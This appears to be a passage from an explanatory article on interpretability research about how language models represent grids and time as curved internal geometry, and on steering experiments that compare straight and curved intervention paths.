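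How often the model encounters a state can also change the distances. In another experiment from the same study, the model read a random walk among words arranged on a five-by-five grid, and its internal vectors came to reflect the grid's layout. The internal grid was rounded, according to the study, because the walk visited the inner words more often than those at the edge. Frequency can therefore affect both how many points fall in a region and how large the region is, which makes density even harder to interpret.

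Other intervention studies also favour curved paths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that, for numerical tasks, controlling a model's predictions requires respecting the geometry of its internal vectors. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns a metric from distances between outputs, so researchers don't have to label the points on a curve in advance.

Gupta and Shenk found that straight and curved paths gave equally natural outputs at most depths in their models. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the difference never exceeded 0.0005. This is compatible with the result for loops, because their curve of time horizons was nearly straight in the middle layers, so the two paths almost coincided. A straight line between opposite points of a loop instead passes through the middle, where the model has no natural state. The one clear exception was Gemma2-2B with indirect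 clues to the time horizon, where the curved path did much better at some depths.

An intervention could also test the spacing of years. In Modell's later paper, adding vectors that follow Llama 2-7b's time curve shifted the release years the model gave for songs, films and books. This shows that the model uses the curve, but not that equal lengths along it have equal effects. If the log scale describes how GPT-2 uses years, an added vector just long enough to change its answer from 1999 to 1998 should change an answer of 1906 to about 1900.
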